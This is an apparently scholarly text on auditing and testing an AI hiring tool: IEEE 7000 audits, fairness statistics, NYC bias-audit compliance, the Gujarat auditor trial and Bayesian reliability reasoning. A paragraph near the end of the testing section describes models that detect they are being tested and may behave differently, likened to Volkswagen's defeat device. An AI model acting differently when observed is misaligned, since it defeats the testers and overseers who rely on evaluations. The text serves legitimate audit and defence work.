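An audit can also reveal missing requirements. If the register lists dignity as a core value but has no EVR for it, the auditor sees an empty row. A laboratory that received only the list of EVRs would have no reason to suspect that one was missing. An audit is therefore better than testing for finding such problems, and a buyer who relied on tests alone could miss them.

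### Four gaps that conformity can leave open

**Stakeholders left out.** An auditor can catch obvious omissions by comparing the list of stakeholders with the concept of operations. If the vendor plans to sell the tool for warehouse jobs, and many applicants for these jobs write in a second language, the design team should have spoken to some of them. But the auditor has to think of the group, and an auditor with a background similar to the team's may well overlook the same people. The standard's overview calls for "a wide range of stakeholders" without saying who they are, so people can also disagree about whether an omission breaches the standard.

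If the vendor had chosen a weaker threshold and written 0.5 in the register instead of 0.8, any auditor would see it. It would probably not count as a failure to conform, since the standard appears to set no minimum. The auditor could only mention it, or check it against a contract or law that does set one.

The history of the threshold can be more revealing. Suppose an early version of the register required a ratio of 0.9, the trial produced 0.84, and the next version required 0.8. The vendor lowered the threshold after seeing the result, though it may have had a good reason. An auditor can find this change in the dated versions of the register, while a laboratory that tests the tool against the current threshold would report only a pass.

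The vendor took past hiring decisions out of the training data to keep the tool from learning to discriminate. The auditor can confirm from the engineers' records that they did this, and when. This does not show that the control works, because the tool could pick up a similar preference from other data or from the language model the vendor rents.

The auditor can, however, check whether the trial supports the vendor's conclusion. Suppose the tool selected 50 of 200 men and 42 of 200 women. The rates are 25% and 21%, and their ratio is 0.84. With so few people, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.59 to 1.20, so the true ratio could be well below 0.8. An auditor who knows some statistics can work this out without running the tool, but a better estimate requires running it on more applications.

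An audit covers a tool only as it was at the time, so if the vendor replaces the language model in March, an audit from January describes a different tool. On a return visit, the auditor can compare the version in the trial report with the version on sale and ask what the vendor did about each change, but nobody independent checks the tool between visits. Some changes may also leave no trace in the vendor's records. The supplier might update its model without announcing it, or applicants might learn which phrases the tool rates highly. An auditor could notice these changes only if the vendor monitors the tool in use and keeps the Value Register up to date, and IEEE 7000 is weak on the stage after release.

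### Files written for the auditor

Sociologists of law call it symbolic compliance when an organisation adopts the visible signs of following a rule, such as a policy or a new office, but otherwise works as it did before. A standard that requires documents is vulnerable to this. After the engineers had finished the ranking tool, a consultant could probably write a respectable Value Register for it in two weeks, and the organisation would have most of the records without having changed the tool.

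Dates in the design record can show that consultation came too late to influence the product. If the first interview with an applicant took place after the vendor had signed its first customers, the interviews can hardly have shaped the design. This need not be deliberate deception. In the telemedicine case, Spiekermann and Winkler found that management was less willing to change its aims because the company had fixed its business purpose before the analysis began.

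An auditor should therefore ask what the process changed, such as whether the team dropped a feature or delayed the launch. The chief technology officer of Yoma, a UNICEF platform that tried value-based engineering, told Spiekermann that the method would mean an 80–85% change in how one designs a system. This is one person's impression, given to one of the method's creators, so a smaller change doesn't prove bad faith. But the auditor should question a vendor further if it completed every activity and changed nothing.

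It also matters whether a second auditor would have reached the same finding. Two auditors will usually agree on whether the ranking of values has a signature, but they may well disagree on whether the vendor consulted widely enough. They can't ask IEEE to settle it, because the notices IEEE attaches to its standards, reproduced in the ISO/IEC/IEEE draft, state that it does not provide interpretations of them. The Joint Research Centre had its two experts confer to resolve disagreements, but the review forms contain only the agreed scores, so a reader can't see how much the experts initially disagreed.

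Measures of agreement between auditors should allow for chance. Suppose two auditors go through the same checklist and each passes 90% of the items. If they chose those items at random, they would still agree on 82% of the checklist, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If they actually agree on 85%, Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, divides their agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which gives (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17. On this scale 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so the 85% would mostly reflect the fact that both auditors pass most items.

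### What certificates cover

If a vendor advertises the ranking tool as "certified to ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000", the international number of IEEE 7000, the claim may mean only that an employee passed an exam. Austrian Standards' *Zertifizierungsprogramm P90 Certified Value-based Engineering Ambassador (VBE-A)* (2024) sets out a scheme that is based on the standard but certifies only the competence of individual people.

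Candidates have an hour to answer 30 multiple-choice questions, half of them about a case study. They may use books, notes and the internet, and need 60% of the points to pass. According to Austrian Standards' *Value-based engineering ambassador*, they also need at least 24 hours of relevant training or a year of relevant professional experience. The certificate lasts three years. Holders should know the standard's contents and be able to help draw up a Value Register, which takes less skill than leading a project.

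CEN-CENELEC's *Austrian Standards receives award for Digital Humanism* describes Austrian Standards as the first standards organisation in Europe to offer such certification for people who support AI projects. It issued 43 certificates in the first nine months, according to *Digital Humanism Starts with Good IT Design*, from WU Vienna, Spiekermann's own university. Having a certified employee is some evidence that the team was competent, but an auditor would still have to check whether that person worked on the ranking tool.

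It is less clear whether anyone certifies organisations or systems against IEEE 7000. According to the standard, organisations can use it to make their value choices transparent to "potential certifiers", among others, so its writers seem to have had some kind of certification in mind. No certification scheme is prominent, although a small or private one may exist. A buyer who receives such a certificate should ask who issued it and what the issuer examined.

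Organisations can be certified to ISO/IEC 42001, the management system standard for AI. In May 2026 the British certifier BSI announced a certificate for a defence supplier after an audit of its AI governance (*Accelleo becomes one of first in its field to achieve AI certification*, 2026). Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for bodies that certify management systems, a company may not present such a certificate as approval of a product. A vendor can therefore mention its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in a brochure, but may not imply that the certifier approved the ranking tool.

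IEEE's ECPAIS programme has separate criteria for certifying the product itself. Soler Garrido and colleagues describe three sets, on accountability, transparency and algorithmic bias. These criteria concern outcomes, and Soler Garrido and colleagues saw them as a complement to process standards such as IEEE 7000. A buyer who wants a certificate for the tool's behaviour would do better to ask about these criteria than about IEEE 7000.

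According to its notices, IEEE does not independently test or verify the information in its standards or the soundness of their judgements. It supplies the standards "AS IS" and "WITH ALL FAULTS", and disclaims any warranty that they are fit for a particular purpose. It tells users to rely on their own judgement or take professional advice on whether a standard suits their case. IEEE attaches these legal notices to all its standards, so they are not a sign that IEEE 7000 is weak. They do mean that a buyer whose conforming tool turns out to discriminate will get no help from IEEE.

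## How ethical requirements are tested and what tests miss

A laboratory testing the ranking tool for the buyer works through seven steps, all of which it should settle before it sees any results. The table shows them for the fairness requirement in the vendor's Value Register, using illustrative figures.

| Step | What the laboratory settles | Fairness in the ranking tool |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | What the tool must achieve, for whom and where | Women and men who apply for warehouse jobs in one country have similar chances of being shortlisted |
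| Metric | The quantity to calculate | The women's selection rate divided by the men's |
| Threshold | The value that separates a pass from a fail | 0.8 |
| Sample | Which cases, and how many | 400 women and 400 men, drawn at random from last year's applicants |
| Procedure | How to run the tool | Version 3, with the settings recruiters use |
| Uncertainty | How far chance could have moved the result | A 95% confidence interval |
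| Decision rule | Which results count as a pass | The whole interval lies at or above 0.8 |

The threshold comes from US employment law. Federal guidelines generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, *Auditing the Audits*, 2025). The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces many of these laws, has called the figure "merely a rule of thumb".

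A general AI standard is unlikely to supply a better number. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) argues that no threshold makes sense across all sectors, since a miss rate that is tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. It proposes that general standards define the methods and that separate documents set the limits for each sector. Even within hiring, a single limit may not work. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes a bias threshold that worked on one dataset but transferred poorly to another, and recommends setting it afresh for each deployment.

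### Working out the 0.8 threshold

Suppose the tool selects 104 of the 400 women and 120 of the 400 men. The selection rates are 26% and 30%, and their ratio is 0.87, above 0.8.

Another 800 applicants would have given a somewhat different ratio. To estimate how different, the laboratory works with the logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error is roughly

√[(1 − 0.26)/104 + (1 − 0.30)/120] ≈ 0.114.

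The 95% interval for the logarithm of the ratio is ln(0.867) ± 1.96 × 0.114, which gives an interval of about 0.69 to 1.08 for the ratio itself. The results are therefore compatible with a tool that slightly favours women or one that falls well short of the threshold.

Whether the tool passes depends on the decision rule. It passes if only the estimate counts, but not under the rule in the table, because the laboratory has not shown that the ratio is at least 0.8. A vendor might prefer a third rule, under which a tool fails only if the whole interval lies below 0.8. That rule is very lenient with samples of this size. If the tool had selected only 80 of the 400 women, the ratio would be 0.67 and the interval would run from 0.52 to 0.85, so the tool would still not fail. The choice of rule determines whether uncertainty counts against applicants or the vendor, and a requirement of "at least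 0.8" alone does not specify which rule to use.

A larger sample narrows the interval. At these selection rates, the laboratory would need about 3,100 people in each group to bring the lower end up to 0.8, assuming the new sample also gives a ratio of 0.87. If 0.87 is the true ratio, about half of all samples will give a lower one, so a tool that complies would still fail about half the time. For an 80% chance of passing, the laboratory would need about 6,300 people per group. Few employers receive that many applications for one kind of job in a year. The laboratory could write artificial applications instead, but the tool may treat real applicants differently.

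### When a test finds no failures

Some requirements allow no failures. For example, the buyer might insist that the tool never mention an applicant's health in a rejection letter. If the laboratory reads 300 letters and finds no such mention, the failure rate is probably low, but it may not be zero.

Let *p* be the true failure rate. The chance of *n* clean letters in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If *n* independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence.

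For 300 letters the limit is 1%, so an employer that sends 20,000 letters a year could still send 200 that discuss somebody's health. To lower the limit to one in 10,000, the laboratory would have to read 30,000 letters without finding a failure. One failure among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

The trials also have to be independent and resemble real use. Three hundred letters to applicants with nearly identical histories provide much less evidence than 300 independent trials would. If none of those applicants mentioned an illness, the test shows almost nothing about whether the requirement is met.

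### Privacy, robustness and transparency

Privacy tests often take the form of an attack. The vendor trained the tool on old applications, and the buyer wants to know whether an outsider could recover something about the people who wrote them. The tester takes 1,000 applications from the training data and 1,000 similar ones that the vendor never used, and tries to tell them apart from the tool's scores alone. The metric is how many of the training applications the attack identifies while wrongly picking no more than ten of the others. An attack that learns nothing would identify about ten by luck. If it identifies 60, the tool is leaking information about who was in the data. (All these figures are illustrative.)

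A stronger attack tries to extract the training data itself. Before training, the vendor plants invented phone numbers in the applications, and the tester later tries to get the letter-writing function to complete them. This test needs the vendor's help and can't cover the training that the supplier of the rented language model did itself. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) lists restricted access to data among the difficulties that algorithm auditors often face.

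A pass means that the laboratory's attacks failed. The rule of three doesn't help here, because attackers don't choose methods at random and will look for one the laboratory didn't try.

To test robustness, the laboratory changes things that shouldn't matter. It saves 1,000 applications in another file format, corrects the spelling or reorders the sections, and counts how many applicants move on or off the shortlist. The buyer might allow 2% to move. But language models can produce different outputs from the same input, so the laboratory first has to run the unchanged applications twice. If 1.5% of applicants move without any change, a result of 2.5% after reformatting is mostly noise. That noise is also a problem, because it means some people get interviews by chance.

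Bisconti and Galisai propose calling a test reproducible if the properties it measures stay stable, even when the outputs differ. A laboratory would fix the software versions and random seeds for a baseline, then vary the conditions in a controlled way and report how much the results differed between runs and between machines. They also describe current evaluation practice as immature. Benchmarks often reward surface pattern matching, and small changes in the data can cause large drops in performance.

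IEEE 7001 rates transparency on levels from 0 (none) to 5, with separate scales for groups such as users, the general public and accident investigators. For users, level 1 is roughly a manual with example scenarios, and level 2 adds interactive training. At level 3 the user can ask why the system has just done something, and at level 4 what it would do in a given situation. At level 5 the system explains itself continuously and adapts to the user. A tester can check most of this by using the system. For example, if the buyer requires level 3, a recruiter can ask the tool why it ranked an applicant 34th and see whether it gives an explanation.

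A higher level is not always worth the extra effort. Soler Garrido and colleagues, who reviewed the draft standard for the Joint Research Centre, thought some of the highest levels were hard to achieve in practice or depended on experimental research methods. They found its material for investigators more immediately useful, including guidance on recording a system's decisions, intermediate states and internal events.

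A tool can provide an explanation that is false. If the explanation for an applicant's rank of 34th is a lack of forklift experience, the tester can add two years of forklift work to the application and run it again. If the rank doesn't change, the explanation is probably false. This second test is more useful to applicants than the first, but a requirement for level 3 alone may not include it.

### What a pass can leave out

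Dignity has no agreed unit of measurement. The laboratory can test whether rejected applicants understand their letters, but a clear letter can still be insulting. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) argues that purely mathematical views of bias cannot capture its effects or prevent discriminatory outcomes. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) points to stereotyping in everyday interactions as a harm outside the allocation of jobs or money. If the tool's letters suggested only to women that warehouse work might be too heavy for them, the selection ratio would not change.

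Fairness has the opposite problem, with too many measures that disagree. In a hypothetical pool of applicants, 500 of 1,000 men and 300 of 1,000 women could do the job. The tool shortlists 60% of the suitable people and 10% of the unsuitable ones, regardless of sex, so it shortlists 350 men and 250 women.

| Measure | Men | Women | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants shortlisted | 60% | 60% | Equal |
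| All applicants shortlisted | 35% | 25% | Ratio 0.71, below 0.8 |
| Shortlisted applicants who are suitable | 86% | 72% | Unequal |

The vendor can fix the second row by shortlisting 30 more women, but then the first row is no longer equal. The same kind of conflict arises with any tool that sometimes shortlists unsuitable people, whenever the share of suitable applicants differs between the sexes. If the tool shortlists suitable men and women at the same rate, and unsuitable men and women at the same rate, its shortlist will be more reliable for one sex than the other. More testing can't settle which row matters most, so someone has to decide and give reasons.

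*AgentFairBench* (2026), a set of tests that uses invented profiles with names suggesting a group, measures the effect of swapping names separately from the selection ratio. If an applicant drops off the shortlist when "Daniel" becomes "Daniela", the name alone changed the decision. This can happen even when the tool's overall ratio looks fine. The tests also compare scores, because a tool can score one group slightly lower without changing any decision. Finally, they check whether a system requires extra evidence about some groups more than others, which current hiring audits do not examine.

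A test can also measure the wrong thing accurately. Construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure, can fail under New York City's rules for hiring audits. For tools that score candidates, auditors calculate the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 200 women and 200 men apply, and 100 of each score above the median, so the ratio of the two groups' rates is 1.0. But the recruiter reads only the top twenty applications, which come from 16 men and 4 women. The rates that matter to applicants are 8% for men and 2% for women, a ratio of 0.25. Gerchick and colleagues criticise the city's audits for relying on metrics that don't represent how employers use the tools.

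The label "suitable" in the table above has the same weakness. If the laboratory takes it from supervisors' past ratings, and the supervisors underrated women, a tool that copies their judgement will look accurate and fair.

Use can differ from the test in less technical ways. The laboratory tests the tool's ranking, but in the employer's hiring process a recruiter may overrule the tool for some applicants and trust it for others. Bisconti and Galisai stress that AI is usually one component of a larger system of people and procedures, and that the risk often arises from how people respond to its output. A recruiter who double-checks every woman the tool ranks highly, but none of the men, can quickly undo a good ratio measured in the test.

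Finally, a system may behave differently because it is being tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars did this until 2015, when regulators exposed software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. A language model may do it without being designed to. Anthropic and OpenAI have both reported since 2025 that their models sometimes generate text during a safety test saying that they seem to be in one. The model inside the ranking tool could plausibly detect a test too, because several thousand applications that differ only in the first name don't resemble normal use. The laboratory can reduce this risk by mixing its test cases with real applications and comparing the results with records of normal use, but it can't easily rule the risk out.

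### New York City's bias audits

These tests depend on testers who want to find the answer. New York City has tried to require such tests through Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and enforced since July 2023. The law covers employers who use automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotion. Each year an independent auditor must calculate how the tool's results differ by sex and by race or ethnicity. The employer must publish a summary and tell candidates about the tool.

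The bias audit required by Local Law 144 is testing in ISO/IEC's terms, but it is not conformity testing because the law sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply, although it may face legal problems under other discrimination laws.

Employers also largely decide whether the law applies to them. The law covers a tool if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore have different duties for the same tool, depending on how they describe their hiring.

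For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the results in October and November 2023. The students searched as a job seeker might, for up to half an hour per employer. Their checked findings came to 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 (5%) had posted a report.

Some of the other 95% may not use such tools, and others may have decided that theirs fall outside the definition, so they did not necessarily break the law. Of 26 employers who answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Outsiders have no way to check, a condition Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

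Only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Employers have an obvious motive to withhold a bad result, because a published ratio of 0.7 could help a rejected applicant sue, while the fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 per violation per day. Wright and colleagues can't prove that employers are hiding bad results, but they consider their data fully consistent with that explanation.

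Gerchick and colleagues later collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. In this larger set, 53% of audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This conflicts less with the figure of nine in 386 than it seems to, because one audit can report many ratios and is counted if any of them is low.

Their more worrying findings concern the data. Auditors may pool records from several employers who use the same tool, so an employer can post an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. About 16% of the reports used test data instead of records from real hiring. In one case the auditor had generated the applicants' scores with a random number function, so the audit did not measure how the tool scores people.

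In 83% of the audits, some applicants' sex or race was missing. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter by assuming that everyone with missing data belonged to one group, and that the tool had selected either all of them or none. The ranking tool, for example, selected 104 of 400 women. If there were another 50 applicants whose sex was unrecorded, and all were women the tool rejected, the women's rate would be 104/450 and the ratio would fall from 0.87 to 0.77. If the tool selected all 50, the rate would be 154/450 and the ratio would rise to 1.14. Calculated this way, 70% of the published ratios could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is extreme. When they spread the people with missing data across groups in the same proportions as the known applicants, the figure was 28%.

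The rules allowed much of this. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) observes that the city left auditors to decide how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Of the seven steps, the law fixes the metric but sets no threshold or decision rule. Employers and their auditors control most of the other steps.

The city did little to check the results. The New York State Comptroller audited its enforcement for the two years to June 2025 and called it ineffective, according to the law firm DLA Piper's summary, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The responsible city department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring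 tools, and 75% never reached the department. The department accepted most of the recommendations and now has more money, more staff and a new research division, according to another law firm's article, *Don’t Try This in New York City* (WilmerHale, 2026). Stricter enforcement would help with missing and defective reports, but the law would still have no threshold.

Under Local Law 144, the employer hires and pays the auditor. The employer may not want a strict test, because a bad result exposes it to lawsuits. A biased tool harms applicants, who don't choose the auditor or see unpublished results. The buyer of the ranking tool is in the same position as the employer. Paying for its own test frees the buyer from the vendor's influence, but the buyer's interests still differ from the applicants'.

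### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

New York's figures can't show how much of the trouble comes from employers paying their own auditors, because there was no comparison group whose auditors were chosen for them. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat had such a group. Since 1996, highly polluting factories there have had to hire private auditors, who visit three times a year, measure emissions and report to the state regulator. The system had safeguards on paper. Auditors needed technical qualifications and recertification every two years, could audit a plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their licence for false reports.

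Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year trial covering 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned 233 plants to a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements.
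- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, unannounced.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to these repeat readings earned more.

The colleges also checked the auditors' reports under the old system by making repeat visits to a sample of its plants near the end of the trial. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the legal limit for airborne particles, and that 73% had readings between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. In the repeat readings, only 19% were in that range and 59% were above the limit. Across all pollutants, the auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant.

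Audit prices also suggest that many auditors skipped some of the measurements and wrote down a number that would satisfy everybody. Plants under the old system paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000.

Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution when the plant wasn't paying them, so better auditors don't seem to explain the drop. The reform did not end false reporting. For particles, 39% of the auditors' readings still fell in the band just below the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat readings.

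Factories also cut pollution under the new system, averaging 0.21 standard deviations less than the other plants about six months after the last audits. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of that gap, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the most extreme readings. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. Those plants also had the strongest reason to cut pollution, since the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

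Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes only as a package, so the trial doesn't show that changing who pays would have been enough. They think the parts depend on one another. With a higher fee but no repeat readings, for instance, auditors could keep the money and still invent the numbers. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had an effect of its own, but that comparison was not randomised.

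Auditing pollution in Gujarat is very different from auditing hiring software, and nobody has shown that AI auditors invent results on this scale. But AI auditors have more room for judgement than someone measuring smoke from a chimney. They can often choose the data, the comparison group and the definition of "selected", so an auditor who wants to please a client may not need to falsify anything.

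The buyer of the ranking tool could copy parts of the Gujarat reform by choosing a laboratory at random from a list of competent ones, agreeing a fixed fee in advance, and paying a second laboratory to repeat a random fifth of the measurements. In Gujarat, the second team could return to the same chimney, typically within a couple of weeks, but a second laboratory can repeat measurements of the ranking tool only if the first has kept the applications and recorded the settings, and the vendor can still supply the exact version tested.

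## How process and test evidence combine

A buyer who has both an audit of the design file and a laboratory report on the ranking tool must still judge how likely the tool is to meet a given requirement. Two favourable reports may deserve different weight, because each should raise the buyer's confidence only to the extent that a compliant tool is more likely than a non-compliant one to receive it.

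### How far a result should move a belief

We can combine process and test evidence using Bayes' rule, which is simplest to apply with odds. A belief of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, and a belief of 90% is odds of 9 to 1.

odds after the result = odds before it × (chance of the result if the tool complies ÷ chance of the result if it does not)

Statisticians call the part in brackets the likelihood ratio. The table applies the rule to a buyer who starts at 50%. All the percentages are illustrative.

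| Result | Chance if the tool complies | Chance if it does not | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the audit | 95% | 80% | 1.19 | 54% |
| Fails the audit | 5% | 20% | 0.25 | 20% |
| Passes the test | 95% | 10% | 9.5 | 90% |
| Fails the test | 5% | 90% | 0.06 | 5% |

Most bad tools pass this audit, so passing it is only weak evidence that a tool is good. An audit like this is mainly useful for its failures, which are strong evidence but which vendors are unlikely to advertise. If the audit's errors are independent of the test's, the buyer can multiply the two likelihood ratios. A tool that passes both then has odds of about 11 to 1 of being good, or a probability of 92%.

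To replace these percentages with real ones, researchers would need an independent team to thoroughly measure a set of tools that auditors had already judged, including tools that failed. They could not work out the 80% from audit reports alone, because those reports do not show which of the approved tools were bad.

The pollution trial in Gujarat by Duflo and colleagues allows a rough calculation of this kind. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, while repeat readings put 59% of plants above it. Even if every plant the auditors failed was truly over the limit, they caught only 7 of every 59 plants that were over it and passed the other 52, or 88%. If the repeat readings were right, a pass had a likelihood ratio of at most 1.13. These auditors were supposed to measure emissions, so test evidence can be as weak as the audit in the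 table when testers have reason to please the client.

### How process evidence can save testing

Process evidence is most useful to a tester when a requirement allows no failures, such as the buyer's rule that rejection letters must never mention an applicant's health. Let *p* be the buyer's belief, before any testing, that the tool never breaks this rule. Assume that a non-compliant tool breaks it in at least a share *q* of letters. As in the rule of three, such a tool gets through *n* independent letters without a failure with a probability of at most (1 − *q*)ⁿ. A compliant tool always gets through. After *n* clean letters, Bayes' rule therefore gives a belief of at least

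*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ).

With *q* = 0.01, a buyer who wants to be 99% sure needs the following number of clean letters:

| Belief before testing | Clean letters needed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 676 |
| 0.5 | 458 |
| 0.9 | 239 |

Raising the starting belief from 0.5 to 0.9 means the buyer needs 219 fewer clean letters. This reduction is the same whatever level of certainty the buyer wants, because the better starting point multiplies the odds by nine and each clean letter multiplies them by about 1.01. The buyer can therefore convert any process evidence into an equivalent number of clean letters. The audit in the first table, with its ratio of 1.19, is equivalent to about 17.

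A single letter that mentions an illness reduces the belief that the tool is compliant to zero, whatever the design file contains, because a compliant tool never writes such a letter.

### What could justify a starting belief of 90%

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how far a development method's past success supports trust in its next product. If someone starts with no opinion about the method, and all *n* of its earlier products succeeded, the next one will succeed with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Eight successes in eight products give a probability of 0.9, and 98 in 98 give 0.99. If one of the eight products had failed, the probability would be 0.8. A method with no record gets 0.5, so the buyer would have to rely on the 458 letters again.

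Evidence other than a record of measured results from the same process can also justify a belief of 90%. If the ranking tool chose every rejection letter from forty fixed texts that a lawyer had read, the buyer could be nearly certain that no letter mentions an applicant's illness, even if the vendor had never sold anything before. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) lists several kinds of evidence that can support a starting belief, including successful use in other settings, detailed analysis of parts of the code, the quality of the development process, and the expertise of the team.

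The forty texts, however, are evidence about the tool itself, which anyone can check without knowing how the team worked. A narrower rule still holds: if the buyer's only reason for confidence is that the team followed a certain process, that confidence needs a measured record. Littlewood and Strigini reach nearly the same conclusion and add that the evidence available at the time supported only modest claims.

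A good development process is only weak evidence that the resulting system is dependable. *Software Reliability and Dependability* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2000) says that a poor process is unlikely to produce very reliable software, but it reports little or no evidence of how much a good process helps and notes that a good process sometimes results in a very unreliable product. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) accepts that a better process can lead to better software but considers the correlation too weak to provide evidence of dependability. In Bayesian terms, a weak correlation still provides some evidence, about as much as the audit that moved the buyer's estimate from 50% to 54%.

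Even if the engineer's figure of 0.9 is a professional judgement, it is also a forecast. If the forecast is good, about nine in ten of the tools the engineer gives that figure should comply, and checking this requires measured results.

Even a good record may not carry over to the next product. Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two software projects are. A vendor might have built eight compliant tools for warehouse jobs and now offer a ninth for nurses, with a new language model. The written process is the same, but under IEEE 7000 much depends on who the Value Lead is and whom the team consults.

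Building a record also takes testing. Starting from 0.5, showing with 99% confidence that each of the eight earlier tools obeyed the health rule would take 8 × 458 = 3,664 letters, and the ninth tool would then need 219 fewer letters. A vendor could build the record with less testing by counting failures in everyday use. The case studies of value-based engineering described earlier counted the values and harms that participants named, so they do not show how often finished systems fail.

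Looking back after two decades in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) argued that following good practice is evidence that software may contain no faults at all, because good practice aims to avoid and remove them. It does not directly support a claim that the software fails, say, less than once in 10,000 uses. They called it astonishing that users of IEC 61508, a widely used safety standard, still could not agree on what following its recommended practices shows about the finished system.

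The 0.8 ratio for fairness needs a different calculation because it isn't a count of failures, but the vendor's record can help here too. For example, the vendor's earlier tools might have had measured ratios centred on 0.95, with 95% of them between 0.81 and 1.11. The laboratory's test of 800 applicants gave a ratio of 0.87 and an interval from 0.69 to 1.08, which was too wide to pass. Combining the record and the test by Bayes' rule gives an estimate of 0.92 and an interval from 0.81 to 1.05, so the tool passes without more testing. The buyer would have to be confident that the new tool is similar to the earlier ones, because the record has more weight than the test in this result.

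### Calculating with incomplete beliefs

A full Bayesian analysis needs a probability for every possible failure rate, and hardly anyone has beliefs that detailed. If assessors invent the missing detail, their conclusions can depend on what they invented. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) looks for claims that remain safe when an expert can state only part of a belief. In this approach, now called conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as "I am 90% sure that this tool never breaks the rule". The calculation then uses the complete set of beliefs that gives the least confidence in the tool while still agreeing with that statement.

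The letter formula is a simple case of this method. The least favourable assumption is that, if the tool breaks the rule, its failure rate is just above *q*, where it is hardest to detect. The formula therefore gives a lower limit on the confidence that the failure rate is at most *q*.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues applied the method to self-driving cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020). They calculated how many miles without a fatality would show, with 95% confidence, that a car is at least as safe as human drivers. A classical analysis, which uses no prior beliefs, requires 275 million miles. An assessor who is already 90% sure that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers needs only 69 million, but one who is 10% sure needs 476 million. Assessors should base their starting belief on how similar systems, checked in similar ways, performed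 over long use, allowing for doubts about the data.

Caution can therefore reduce the amount of testing as well as increase it, but the reduction depends on a clean record. In an example with 43 deaths, the conservative method required about sixteen times as many miles as the classical one, even with a starting belief of 90%.

Zhao and colleagues also studied what happens when the developer updates a car after 69 million clean miles. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, all the old miles count and no new ones are needed. At 99% certainty the new version needs about 19 million more miles, and at 80% about 170 million, which is far more than the first version needed. This is because the assessor's strong initial belief applied to the old version, while the assessor believes only that the new one is probably no worse. A vendor that replaces the language model in the ranking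 tool with one it calls "probably at least as good" should not expect the old test results to count for much. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) extends this reasoning to new conditions, such as when a car driven only in autumn and winter has to drive in spring and summer. A hiring tool that moves from warehouse jobs to office jobs raises the same difficulty.

These calculations also depend on the quality of the test records. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) considered records that show when a safety monitor failed but not whether it braked for nothing or missed a real danger. They found that such records can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when an assessor tries to use them cautiously. A log that lists "four errors" by the ranking tool has the same defect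 if it does not show which errors were rejections of suitable people and which were shortlistings of unsuitable people.

Most of the figures above assume that trials are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) drops this assumption. It finds that when the other evidence is weak, a cautious assessor's confidence can eventually fall as failure-free runs accumulate, because a long series of successes may mean only that the runs were alike.

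### Failure rates too low to demonstrate

Safety engineers often need far lower failure rates than a buyer of hiring software would ask for. A common requirement for civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a system has run for some period without failing, an assessor with no prior belief about it should give it an even chance of running that long again without failing. A billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years, would therefore give only an even chance of a billion more.

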